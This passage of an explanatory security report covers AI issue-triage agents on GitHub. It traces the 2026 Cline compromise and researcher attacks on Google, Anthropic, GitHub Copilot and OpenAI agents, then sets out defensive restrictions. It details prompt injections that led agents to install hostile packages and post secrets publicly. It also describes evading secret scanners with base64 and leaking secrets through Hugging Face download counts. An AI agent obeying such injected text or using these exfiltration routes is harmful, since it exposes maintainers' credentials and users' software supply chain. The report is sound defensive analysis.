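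A weekly review limit controls spending but creates a queue. The Next.js agent reviews up to 100 inactive issues every Monday, starting with those it has never examined. Investigating each issue in the original backlog took 30 minutes on average, so at that rate the weekly review would use at most 50 hours of agent time. If an attacker filed 1,000 plausible issues and maintainers left them open, the issues would become eligible for review after 30 days without activity. They could then fill the weekly quota for ten weeks, delaying the review of genuine reports.

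Large numbers of poor contributions are well documented, but they aren't necessarily attempts to exhaust a budget. Raskin and colleagues counted 335 pull requests marked as slop in July 2026. One repository, huggingface/transformers, had 454 over the two-year period, from 298 different authors. Nothing suggests that these people were working together to exhaust anyone, though the effect on maintainers' attention may be much the same as that of a deliberate attack.

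Maintainers also need attention to catch their agent's mistakes. They gave no reason for 439 of the slop decisions. Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers may have been fatigued, had a policy of not answering such submissions, or discussed them elsewhere. If fatigue is part of the reason, a flood of submissions makes human review less reliable just when the agent is handling the most issues.

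Per-account limits would help only with the most persistent submitters. The most active author in the study opened 52 slop pull requests, but the median author opened one. A lifetime limit of one per person across all the projects would still have let through 1,074 of the 1,786. A weekly limit on total agent runs covers the submissions that per-account limits miss, provided maintainers can move an urgent issue ahead of the queue.

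### Decisions that people can undo

Projects can still use AI triage. A wrong verdict does little damage if the project can notice and reverse it, so the least risky designs leave the final action to a person. GitHub's duplicate suggestions are the mildest version, because the reporter sees them before filing and can ignore them. A comment or label on an open issue also leaves the report where people can find it. Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a middle course for spam. Its *Setting up spam detection in your community* explains that a forum can send suspicious posts to a review queue and choose whether to hide them in the meantime.

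Having an agent label issues instead of closing them is safe only if nothing else acts on the labels. A project that adopts a labelling agent should check whether any script closes, hides or escalates issues with those labels.

This caution means that somebody still has to make the decisions. The Next.js developers had an average of 36 new reports a week and a backlog of 2,244, and they eventually let their agents close the clearest cases. An issue must score at least 80 for confidence. A second agent then looks for reasons to keep it open, and the issue closes only if both agents agree. The developers started with a limit of 25 closures a week, which also limits the damage from a successful manipulation. The second agent is a useful check on the first one's reasoning, but it may be misled by the same comment.

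Anyone whose report the system closes should have a way to object. On Next.js, a person who opened an issue, or commented on it before it closed, can have it reopened automatically by replying with a reason within 14 days. Honest reporters don't have to convince the agent that rejected their report, but spammers can take advantage of this too, as they can with LobeHub's thumbs-down. A sensible compromise is to reopen the issue automatically once and send any second dispute to a maintainer.

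A low number of appeals doesn't prove that the decisions were right. By 4 September 2026 the Next.js project had closed 1,462 issues and reopened three, which Hernanz takes as a sign that most decisions were correct. They may well have been, since maintainers had reviewed the agent's evidence. But some of the reports were years old, so their authors may have stopped paying attention, and the 14-day window was still open for the most recent closures. Similarly, only 4.1 per cent of authors protested when projects flagged or closed their pull requests as slop, but people who think a decision is wrong can leave without protesting.

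A project can get a better estimate by having a maintainer check a random sample of rejected issues. In the illustration with 100 spam issues, the classifier removed 113 issues, 18 of them genuine. A random sample of 20 removals would have about a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, but only an 18 per cent chance of including any particular report. Sampling therefore works well for measuring ordinary errors but would usually miss an attacker's attempt to get one particular issue rejected, so the person who filed the report needs to be able to appeal.

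Appeals and samples come too late if a verdict has already given an outsider access to something. In microsoft/agent-framework, the attacker wanted the classifier to open a security gate. Nobody who benefits from a wrong pass will complain about it. Nakibly and Babo advise that a model's verdict should never open a security gate alone. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. The model can still reject issues, as long as the issues it passes still wait for a maintainer.

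## The Cline compromise of February 2026

The triage agent at Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, could run shell commands, so an attacker could do far more with it than forge a single verdict. On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The theft probably began with an issue title.

Cline publishes its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and distributes extensions for code editors. Adnan Khan, who had earlier found the editing flaw in GitHub's Copilot agent, described the weakness in *Clinejection* (2026). *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account. The timeline below combines dates from both accounts with records that Michael Bargury recovered from GH Archive for *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

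| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds an AI triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 28 January | An account named glthub-actions files an issue with an injection in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
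| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that stolen credentials still work |
| 11 February | Cline says it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 | cline@2.3.0 appears on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

### A shell for anyone who could open an issue

The workflow ran claude-code-action on every new issue, and any GitHub user could trigger it. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and could edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

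The workflow also pasted the issue's title into the prompt. Khan made the title look like an error message and used it to tell the agent to install a helper package before continuing the triage. The package's address seemed to point to Cline's own repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes commits from a fork reachable through the original repository's address, so an attacker can put code in their own copy and make it look like Cline's.

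An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation. Once Claude started the installation, it had no chance to inspect that script. Khan tested this on a mirror of the repository with his own API key, and Claude ran the code in every attempt, although he doesn't say how many there were.

Snyk advises projects to keep issue titles out of prompts. This alone might not have stopped the attack, since RyotaK's attack worked through text that Claude had fetched with a tool. Restricting who can trigger the agent would have stopped it, but would have left outsiders' issues untriaged. Removing the shell would have broken the attack chain with little loss of function, since an agent can sort issues with a few specific GitHub commands. Khan also recommends removing the file-editing tools, which is sensible because an agent that can edit files might change one that a later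 step runs.

### From the triage job to the release job

Running code in the triage job didn't give an attacker the publishing tokens. The job's only credentials were a workflow token, which could read the repository and edit issues, and an Anthropic API key. To reach the publishing tokens, an attacker needed the build cache, where GitHub keeps files such as downloaded dependencies so that later jobs start faster.

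Workflows that run on a repository's default branch share one cache, and any of them can write to it. Willison's *Clinejection* (2026), a short summary of Khan's post, says the triage and nightly release workflows used the same cache key, the name under which GitHub stores an entry. But according to Khan and Rizwan, a workflow can write to the cache even if it doesn't explicitly use caching. Removing a caching step from the triage workflow would therefore not have protected the release job. The release job's key combined the runner's operating system with a hash of the project's dependency list, so an attacker could work out the key from the public repository.

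GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, and the triage job lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub had changed its storage rules on 20 November 2025. It had previously cleared out excess entries every 24 hours, but now it removes the least recently used ones as soon as a repository exceeds 10 GB, unless the owner pays for more space. An attacker can use this rule to replace entries:

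1. Code in the triage job fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk.
2. GitHub deletes the older, genuine entries to make room.
3. The attacker's code saves tampered entries under the names that the nightly release job will look for.
4. At about 2 am UTC, the release job restores the tampered files, and the attacker's code runs in a job that holds the publishing tokens.

The first three steps take minutes and need only one run of the triage workflow. Khan had already published Cacheract, a tool that automates them. It tampers with the component that copies the repository onto the runner, so the attacker's code runs when that component cleans up at the end of the job.

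Cline could have stopped the attack at this step by not restoring cached files in any job that held publishing tokens. Its production release workflow already followed this rule, but its nightly one didn't. The rule adds a few minutes to each build, and it also protects releases if an attacker takes over another workflow in the repository.

### Nightly tokens that worked for production

The tokens that Cline's nightly jobs used to publish test versions could also publish production releases, so anyone who stole them could publish to all of Cline's users. The Visual Studio Code Marketplace and Open VSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release.

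Khan recommended a separate publisher and package for nightly versions. An attacker with a stolen nightly token could then have reached only the people who install those versions. In its first reply to Khan, Cline said that the exposure was reduced because maintainers had to approve production releases. But someone with a stolen token can skip that approval by uploading a release outside the project's workflow.

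npm also offers trusted publishing, in which a workflow proves its identity with a short-lived credential and the project needs no permanent token. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, says all earlier legitimate releases of the command-line tool had used it. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the registry's metadata that Cline had left publishing by ordinary token switched on as well. Switching it off would have made the stolen npm token useless, although it wouldn't have protected the extensions. An attacker with code in the nightly job might also have been able to publish through that job while it ran.

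### An unanswered report and a missed token

On 1 January Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private channel and emailed Cline's security address. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He emailed again on 7 February and received only a ticket number, so he published two days later. The first known attempt to attack Cline this way came 27 days after his first report. If Cline had acted on that report during the first three weeks of January, the workflow would have been gone before the attempt.

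Removing the workflow on 9 February did not revoke tokens that someone had already stolen. Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension stores, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. To check the work, its staff looked at npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens but didn't list the exposed one.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded the information to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token and that all 41 npm versions released during the exposure matched its source code. Snyk lists this as a second credential rotation, but Cline's later correction mentions only the one on 9 February. Either way, the exposed npm token still worked on 17 February. Cline then told Khan that his warning had been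 right and that it should have investigated more carefully.

Testing the exposed token after the clean-up would have revealed the mistake, because npm would still have accepted it. This test was the last chance to prevent the unauthorised release, and it didn't depend on fixing anything else in the chain.

### How the token was stolen

OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces Cline's advisory, confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised npm token but doesn't explain how that party got it. Rizwan confirms that the triage workflow was vulnerable and that the token had been exposed, but he describes the cache route as something an attacker "could" do, not as something Cline traced. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft.

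Khan tested only the start of the chain, from the issue title to code running on the mirror. He based the rest on Cline's workflow files and on his use of Cacheract elsewhere, and he says he didn't test the attack openly on Cline's repository. His work shows that the attack was feasible but doesn't show that anyone carried it out.

The best evidence that someone poisoned the cache comes from the nightly release jobs. Several failed without output between 31 January and 3 February, during the clean-up step that Cacheract hijacks. Khan considers genuine failures of that step extremely rare and thinks someone had tampered with the cache, possibly using Cacheract, his own tool. Rizwan credits him with identifying "indicators of compromise" in these workflows. However, Khan explains that this kind of failure occurs when the tampering is malformed or doesn't suit the runner. The failed runs are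 therefore good evidence of tampering but weaker evidence that those runs leaked tokens.

The Hacker News (2026) presents the full chain as fact. The chain is the most likely explanation, because it accounts for the hostile issue, the failed jobs and the later use of an npm token in the right order, but it is still an inference. Snyk's statement that someone "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure is slightly misleading. The vulnerable workflow no longer existed by then, so whoever published cline@2.3.0 must have used a token stolen earlier.

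### Who was responsible

The hostile issue, #8904, came from an account whose name had a lower-case L in place of the "i" in "github", so it looked like an official GitHub account. The account forked Cline's repository at 03:39 UTC on 28 January and filed the issue 12 minutes later. Within about five minutes it had closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". GH Archive preserved the original title, which contained a request for the agent to install a helper package.

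Khan published his findings 12 days later, but anyone could have read the test issues in his public repository since 2 January, and #8904 used the same invented package name as some of them. According to Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan says that another actor found his test material and used it against Cline. This is likely, because an attacker would hardly have chosen the same name by chance. Someone might still have found the flaw itself without Khan's material, since Aikido had already described this kind of misconfiguration. A private test repository would have kept the working example from the attacker, but it wouldn't have made Cline's workflow safer.

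It is much less clear that the owner of this account also published cline@2.3.0. Bargury attributes both to the same unknown actor with "HIGH confidence". But mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a working record of his investigation from the previous day, rates that link "LOW" because no direct evidence connected the account to the npm release. It rates the copying from Khan's test repository "MEDIUM". The published report gives no new evidence to justify the higher rating for the npm release.

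Bargury investigated with Raptor, an AI tool built on Claude Code. An earlier draft in the transcript gave medium confidence to the theory that Khan himself ran the account, until Khan denied it. The published report also says the attacker compromised the tokens in the same minute that #8904 was opened, but that can't be right if they leaked through a nightly job that hadn't run yet. Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the issue the confirmed point of entry, but the archived issue shows only what the attacker told the agent to do, not whether the agent did it.

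The report suggests that the attacker was a bug hunter, partly because the same account had just targeted a New Relic test repository that invited such attempts. The package was harmless, which fits this theory, but publishing an unauthorised release to thousands of users goes well beyond reporting a bug. Nobody has publicly established who published it or why.

### Downloads and harm

cline@2.3.0 contained the same program as version 2.2.3. The only differences were the version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that can use a computer's terminal and files. Users of Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

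The release was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline deprecated it, according to Likhith. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which takes its headline from another blog, treats these downloads as 4,000 compromised machines. But one machine can download a package more than once, and security scanners download packages without installing them. Plate counted 418,545 downloads of Cline in the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours, so 4,000 looks like normal traffic for the package. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some machines did install it.

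Researchers disagreed about how dangerous those installations were. Likhith considers OpenClaw a valuable tool for an attacker because its background service, the Gateway, can keep running after a restart and has broad access to the machine. Plate replies that the added script neither installed nor started the Gateway, and thinks the attack was more like a prank. A commenter on LWN's post adds that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it an API key for a model.

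Plate's view fits this release better, because Likhith mostly describes what OpenClaw could do once it was running. Likhith also mentions a serious vulnerability in older versions, but the script installed the latest one. Rizwan says nobody accessed or stole user data. Plate told affected users that they didn't need to replace their credentials, while Snyk recommended replacing any that were accessible on the machine.

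The advisory rates the incident as low severity, though OSV (2026) lists the release in its database of malicious packages. The low rating is reasonable for the damage done, but the same script could have installed software that steals passwords. The Visual Studio Code extension, with more than 5 million installs, would have been a better target because many copies update automatically. If the nightly jobs leaked the extension's token in early February, the attacker had about a week to use it before Cline replaced it. Cline's audit found no unauthorised extension releases from that period.

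cline@2.3.0 appeared at 3:26 am Pacific time. StepSecurity, Likhith's company, flagged it 14 minutes later because it came from an ordinary user account and lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases had. Cline didn't publish a replacement until nearly eight hours after the release appeared. Users could have avoided the compromised version by waiting two days before installing new versions, the default delay in one of StepSecurity's tools.

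### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI triage workflows and says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell access. This is safer than restricting the old agent, but people now have to do the work it did. No workflow that handles publishing credentials uses the cache anymore, and npm releases now rely only on trusted publishing, with no permanent tokens. When Cline replaces a credential, its staff must now test directly that the old one no longer works instead of relying on a management page.

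By 24 February Cline was also setting up a process for vulnerability reports, with response deadlines and a monitored inbox, and arranging outside audits. Khan had recommended separate publishing identities for the nightly and production extensions, but Rizwan's list of changes doesn't include them. If the two still share an identity, someone who steals a nightly token could publish an update to every user of the production extension.

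## Flaws found in the vendors' own triage agents

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI ran agents similar to Cline's in their own repositories, and between late 2025 and August 2026 researchers reported ways to take over agents at all three. Cline's compromise was therefore not just one small company's mistake, although Cline had switched on a setting that Anthropic marks as risky. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products, which is a reason to be careful with their estimates of how many firms have the problem. Their technical findings are better supported, because the vendors fixed flaws, paid for reports or published advisories.

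### Google's issue triage

Daelman's *PromptPwnd* (December 2025) described an attack on the workflow that triaged issues in google-gemini/gemini-cli. Daelman works for Aikido, which sells a scanner for this kind of flaw. The workflow held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a workflow token that could write to issues and pull requests. Its settings listed only four shell commands: `echo` and GitHub's commands for viewing, editing and commenting on an issue.

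A triage agent has a use for every GitHub command on that short list. But the editing command puts whatever text it receives on a public page, including any credentials. Daelman's test issue contained a complaint about a login button, followed by a block of text disguised as further project instructions. The agent followed them and replaced the issue's body with the job's tokens. Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real token leaked. Aikido says Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

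Daelman also claims that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. The post doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check the figure. Daelman acknowledges that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route to exploitation.

In April 2026 researchers found another way into the same repository's triage workflow. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that a Pillar Security scanner had flagged a similar workflow in another Google repository, google/draco. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. The agent ran in "yolo" mode, which approves every tool call without asking a person.

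Pillar tested google/draco directly with an issue that led the agent to read the environment variables of its parent process, the program that had started the agent's shell, and copy them into the issue's public body. The variables included a Gemini API key and credentials that the workflow used to prove its identity to other services. Pillar blanked the text and reported the leak on 16 April, and Google deleted the issues that day. This is stronger evidence than Aikido's private test because a live Google workflow published its credentials.

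The gemini-cli repository used the same template. Google's developers had tried to keep the workflow token from the agent, and a comment in the file explained that the step ran on untrusted input. But the component that copies the repository onto the runner had already saved the token in a configuration file, the weakness that Isbarov and colleagues describe. Pillar worked out how an outsider could get from there to the project's code:

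1. The issue leads the agent to send the saved token to the attacker's server and then wait five minutes. The token stays valid because the job is still running.
2. The token can't change code, but it can start other workflows. The attacker uses it to start a smoke test, a quick check that the program runs, and points the test at a copy of the code that the attacker controls.
3. The smoke-test job holds a token with write access to the code. The attacker's copy sends that token out too.
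4. The attacker uses the second token to push code to the main branch.

The triage job had permission to start workflows, which labelling doesn't require. That permission connected it to a more powerful job, as the shared cache did at Cline.

Pillar ran the whole chain on copies of the two workflows in its own organisation after relaxing the labelling agent's system prompt. The test therefore shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection, but not whether the original prompt would have prevented one. The leak from google/draco suggests that the original prompt would have offered little protection.

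Lisichkin found the workflow in at least eight other Google repositories and traced its spread to the examples and best-practice page that Google published for run-gemini-cli. According to Pillar's summary, Google patched the flaw two days after the report, but Pillar's timeline shows that Google disabled the workflow in several repositories on 17 April and released the corrected software on 24 April.

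Google's advisory, reproduced in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), rates the problem 10.0, the maximum severity. According to the advisory, yolo mode ignored detailed limits on shell commands, so a project that had allowed only `echo` had in practice allowed any command. Gemini CLI 0.39.1 applies the limits in yolo mode too. Google also blocked several ways of hiding one command inside another, according to Lisichkin. Enforcing the limits alone wouldn't have stopped Daelman's attack, which needed only the permitted editing command.

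The same advisory covers a flaw that an attacker could exploit through a pull request. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted settings files in the folder it was working on. If the folder held code from an outsider's pull request, a malicious settings file could make the runner execute commands. Gemini CLI now requires the project to declare the folder trusted first.

The first attack on gemini-cli recorded in Nakibly and Babo's census came almost seven weeks before the corrected release, but there is no evidence that it worked.

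### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, the day before Pillar's report to Google, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). Guan calls the method "Comment and Control", a pun on the command-and-control servers that criminals use to direct malware, because GitHub carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped extend the attack beyond the first agent.

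That agent was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. It pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, put no limits on Claude's tools, and passed on all of the job's environment variables. In Guan's test repository, a hostile title led Claude to list the running processes and their environment variables. Claude then reported an Anthropic API key and a workflow token as a "security finding" in a public comment. Both also appeared in the job's log, where few maintainers would look. Lyons (2026) points out in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that an attacker could then change the title back to something ordinary and close the pull request.

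Guan reported this in October 2025. Anthropic rated it 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 in November. Anthropic also blocked `ps`, the command that lists processes. Guan considers the block inadequate because other commands can read the same information from the files where Linux describes each process.

The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action started with an issue title and continued in comments. One comment imitated the layout of the agent's prompt and added a "trusted content" section claiming that it was safe to share the API key. The agent posted the key as a public comment, and Google paid $1,337. In response, Google added protective wording to the system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, but did not change the agent's tools.

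Lisichkin says that the model in Pillar's tests refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but followed an injection that didn't mention secrets. A project shouldn't count on such refusals, because Guan's and Daelman's injections both named the Gemini key and the agents still published it.

The third target was GitHub's Copilot coding agent, in the demonstration that Techzine summarises. The instructions were in an issue's hidden text, and they took effect once someone assigned the issue to Copilot. GitHub had added three defences around the agent, and Guan got past each of them:

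- **Environment filtering.** GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell. The parent process and a helper process kept them, and a command in the shell could still read both.
- **Secret scanning.** GitHub checked each change for strings that begin like known tokens. Guan had the agent encode the data in base64, which disguised those beginnings.
- **A network firewall.** The firewall blocked most outside addresses but had to allow GitHub, because the agent's job is to push code there.

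Copilot committed a 158-kilobyte file to a pull request, and Guan decoded four credentials from it. GitHub initially closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan sent code from the agent showing that GitHub had meant to filter those variables, and paid $500 in March 2026. In its final reply, GitHub called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

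Techzine reports that GitHub also published plans that month for an outbound firewall and for secrets that only particular jobs can use. Restricting secrets this way would leave fewer for an agent to leak. The firewall would do little against this attack if it still let the agent write to GitHub.

### Repeated repairs to Claude Code Action

Claude Code Action also protected secrets from shell commands but not from its Read tool, which opens files. When a project lets people without write access start the action, Anthropic runs Claude's shell commands in a sandbox and removes sensitive environment variables from it. Microsoft found that the Read tool ran outside that sandbox, in the main process. Linux presents a process's environment variables as a file, so the tool could read the Anthropic API key there.

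Microsoft tested this in a lab workflow with the sandbox protections switched on. Its injected text described the task as a compliance review and told Claude to leave out the first seven characters of the value, which identify it as an Anthropic key. Without them, neither Claude nor GitHub's secret scanner treated the string as a key, and an attacker could add them back. The test exposed Microsoft's own key and doesn't show that anyone used the flaw against a real project.

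Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it six days later in Claude Code 2.1.128, which refuses to read several of these process files. Guan had warned about the same files two weeks before Microsoft's report, in connection with Anthropic's other action.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which does automated penetration testing, found three more routes one after another. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on his August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes them.

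The first used `git push`, the command that uploads code, which Anthropic had approved in advance. Anthropic ran 23 checks on shell commands, mostly for punctuation and patterns that attackers use to add extra commands. But one of git's ordinary options names a program to run at the receiving end. If the destination is the local folder, that program runs on the runner. According to the notes, Meged demonstrated this on Anthropic's own repository with its default configuration and could take every secret in the workflow. The notes describe the attacker opening an issue and mentioning @claude, but not how an outsider would pass the write-access check that the action normally applies.

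Anthropic removed most shell commands. Claude Code still approved more than 40 commands automatically because they only read data, and it restricted only some of them to the project's folder. The restriction covered `cat`, which prints a file, but not `tac`, which prints the same lines in reverse order, so `tac` could read files anywhere on the runner. Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in seeing how an attacker could steal data. Meged then used the action's public run summary to publish the secrets, and Anthropic blocked that method.

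The last route leaked a secret through a public download counter, without the agent ever contacting the attacker's server. Claude's web-fetching tool could visit about 98 approved sites without asking, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model. Meged created 64 repositories there, one for each character the secret could contain. Meged used the injected text to tell Claude to fetch a file from the matching repository for each character in the secret, and the increase in that repository's download count revealed the character.

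GitHub's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records this flaw in every version of Claude Code from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says that Anthropic's fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy, and that each one closed the specific hole he had reported. But he also learned from each patch where to look next.

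### OpenAI's duplicate finder

Meged's attack on OpenAI targeted a workflow that looked for duplicate issues. The workflow ran Codex twice in one job. The first run read the outsider's issue and classified it, with strict instructions and supposedly no tools. A conventional script then checked the classification, and the second run applied the label using a GitHub token.

Both runs worked in the same folder, and Codex treats a file called AGENTS.md in that folder as project instructions. According to the notes, an issue could lead the first run to write an AGENTS.md file there, so that run must have been able to create files even without other tools. The classification would still pass the script's check, and the second run would then load the attacker's instructions while it had the token.

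OpenAI fixed the duplicate finder by splitting the work into two jobs, as in its issue labeller, and giving each job its own copy of the repository. It also made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects. The notes don't include a date for the fix.

### The cases compared

| Case | Starts from | What the agent could reach | What the test showed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
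| Daelman: Gemini CLI triage | Issue | API key, cloud token, workflow token | Test tokens in the issue body | Within four days of the report, in 2025 |
| Lisichkin: Google's triage template | Issue | Secrets in the parent process, workflow token on disk | Live leak from google/draco; route to the main branch on copies | 24 April 2026 |
| Guan: Claude Code Security Review | Pull request | API key, workflow token | Both in a public comment and the log | Block on one command and a documentation warning, 2025 |
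| Guan: Gemini CLI Action | Issue and comments | API key | Key in a public comment | Added prompt wording, date not given |
| Guan: Copilot | Issue that a maintainer assigns | Four credentials | All four in a pull request | Further restrictions under study, April 2026 |
| Microsoft: Claude Code Action | Issue, pull request or comment | API key | Key read in a lab, minus its first characters | 5 May 2026 |
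| Meged's talk: Claude Code Action | Issue | All workflow secrets | Three successive routes out | Three rounds, the last by June 2026 |
| Meged's talk: OpenAI's duplicate finder | Issue | Token for labelling | Attacker's instructions loaded by the second run | Separate jobs, date not given |

Most of the attacks start from an issue, and only the one on Claude Code Security Review needs a pull request. GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from forks, so, as Guan acknowledges, a project has to override that protection before an outsider's pull request can expose its secrets in this way. But Google's triage jobs had their API keys available when they ran on an outsider's issue.

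In several cases, the vendor hid secrets from one tool or process but left them readable by another. Google withheld the workflow token from the agent's environment but left it on disk. GitHub and Anthropic removed secrets from the shell's environment, but researchers found the original values in the parent process or through a file-reading tool. The secrets were on the same runner as the agent, so none of these attacks required breaking into a separate machine.

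Commands that looked safe also did more than the vendors intended. Editing an issue can publish a password, and uploading code can start a program. According to Meged, the software classifies a command as safe at one step, and a later step relies on that classification when it no longer holds. For example, reading a file is harmless unless the next step prints the result on a public page.

The stolen data often left through GitHub itself, in an issue, a comment, a pull request or a log. Blocking unknown internet addresses would have stopped Pillar's second test, which used an outside server, but not the test on google/draco, where the agent wrote to its own issue.

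### Who should have warned users

Guan objected that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had paid for his reports without publishing advisories or assigning CVE numbers. He told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned vulnerable versions, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable". None of the companies answered her questions.

Pinning a tool to a fixed version protects a project from tampered releases, which were the danger in RyotaK's bypass of Anthropic's permission check, but it also blocks security fixes. By default, run-gemini-cli downloads the latest Gemini CLI, so most of its users would have received Google's April fix automatically, and only those who had pinned a version needed a warning.

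The vendors gave reasons for treating some of these problems as limits of the product. Anthropic told Guan that it had not designed Claude Code Security Review to withstand prompt injection. In its documentation, Anthropic tells projects to use the action only on trusted pull requests and recommends that a maintainer approve workflow runs for all outside contributors. GitHub described the Copilot exposure as a known consequence of how the agent runs. In its advisory, Google acknowledges flaws in its software but also tells users they must review their own workflows.

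A vendor can't keep hostile text out of a product whose purpose is to read submissions, and only the project knows which credentials a job needs, so there is a sound argument for making safe configuration the user's task. But Meged used the configuration that Google recommended for untrusted input, and the software didn't enforce it, so a careful maintainer could have followed the instructions and still been exposed. It is also hard to expect volunteers to configure these agents safely when the companies that make them had trouble doing so.

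A warning in the documentation is a poor substitute for an advisory, because people who have already installed the action have little reason to reread the page. But advisories work best for software with version numbers, and some of these flaws were in workflow files that other projects had copied. Upgrading Gemini CLI, for example, doesn't remove an unnecessary permission from a copied workflow.

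The complaint that vendors publish nothing is now partly out of date. Google issued its advisory nine days after Guan's post and credited Meged and Pillar. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which covers Anthropic's download-counter flaw, is dated 17 June, well before Meged's talk.

Google's CVE record took longer and is less complete. Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) appeared on 24 June, two months after the advisory, with an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no known exploitation. The record describes only the malicious settings file, so a maintainer who runs Gemini on issues but never on outsiders' code could wrongly conclude that their triage agent was safe. However, the record links to the full advisory, and the same upgrade fixes both flaws.

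Meged has a different objection, about bounties. He thinks Anthropic was right to pay him and says it treated him well, but he thinks paying for one bug at a time lets a vendor consider each case closed while the underlying weakness remains. He prefers Google's response because Google described its change as an update to the trust model, which let users know that the problem was larger than a single faulty command.

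## Limiting what a triage agent can do

Anthropic and Google fixed their agents one attack route at a time, and researchers kept finding others. A project can assume that some issue will eventually manipulate the model, and remove anything the model could use to do harm. Isbarov and colleagues distinguish defences that work inside the model's context, such as markings around untrusted text, from defences that the workflow infrastructure enforces independently of the model. For example, a read-only token cannot be used to write to the repository, however an issue is worded.

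### Six restrictions

| Restriction | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Editing or closing issues, pushing code, starting other workflows | A separate job has to apply the agent's results |
| No secrets in the job | Theft of API keys and publishing tokens | The project has to keep the model's key somewhere else |
| No shell | Running commands and installing packages | The agent can't reproduce bugs |
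| No outbound network | Sending data to an attacker's server, downloading an attacker's code | The agent can't open linked logs or outside documentation |
| No cache or storage shared with release jobs | Planting files that a release job later runs | Slower release builds |
| One repository only | Reading the organisation's other private code | The agent can't look for duplicates or answers in private sister projects |

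An agent that only chooses labels loses almost nothing under these rules. They cost more if the agent is supposed to investigate.

A read-only token stops an agent from making changes, but the agent can still disclose anything the token lets it read. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* advises projects to grant any extra permission explicitly in the workflow file, where an unnecessary one is easier to notice. In Google's triage job, permission to start other workflows was enough to open a route to the main branch. A labeller doesn't need the code, so it can also skip copying the repository onto the runner, a step that can leave a token on the disk.

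Removing every secret from a triage job is hard, because the job needs a key to use a paid model. The project can keep that key away from the agent by having a separate program call the model. The job doesn't need publishing tokens, so it shouldn't have them.

Removing an agent's shell access provides less protection if the agent can still read files, as Microsoft's test of the Read tool showed. An agent that only labels issues needs neither a shell nor a file-reading tool.

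Network limits must still let the agent reach the model and usually GitHub, where it may be able to publish what it has read. A list of permitted addresses is also unsafe if any site on it can be used to leak data. Meged showed this by leaking a secret through download counts on an approved site.

As at Cline, the cache rule has to apply to the release job, not the triage job. The last restriction, which keeps the agent from reading other private repositories, is often the default because the workflow token covers only the repository where the job runs. The agent can read the others only if somebody gives it another credential.

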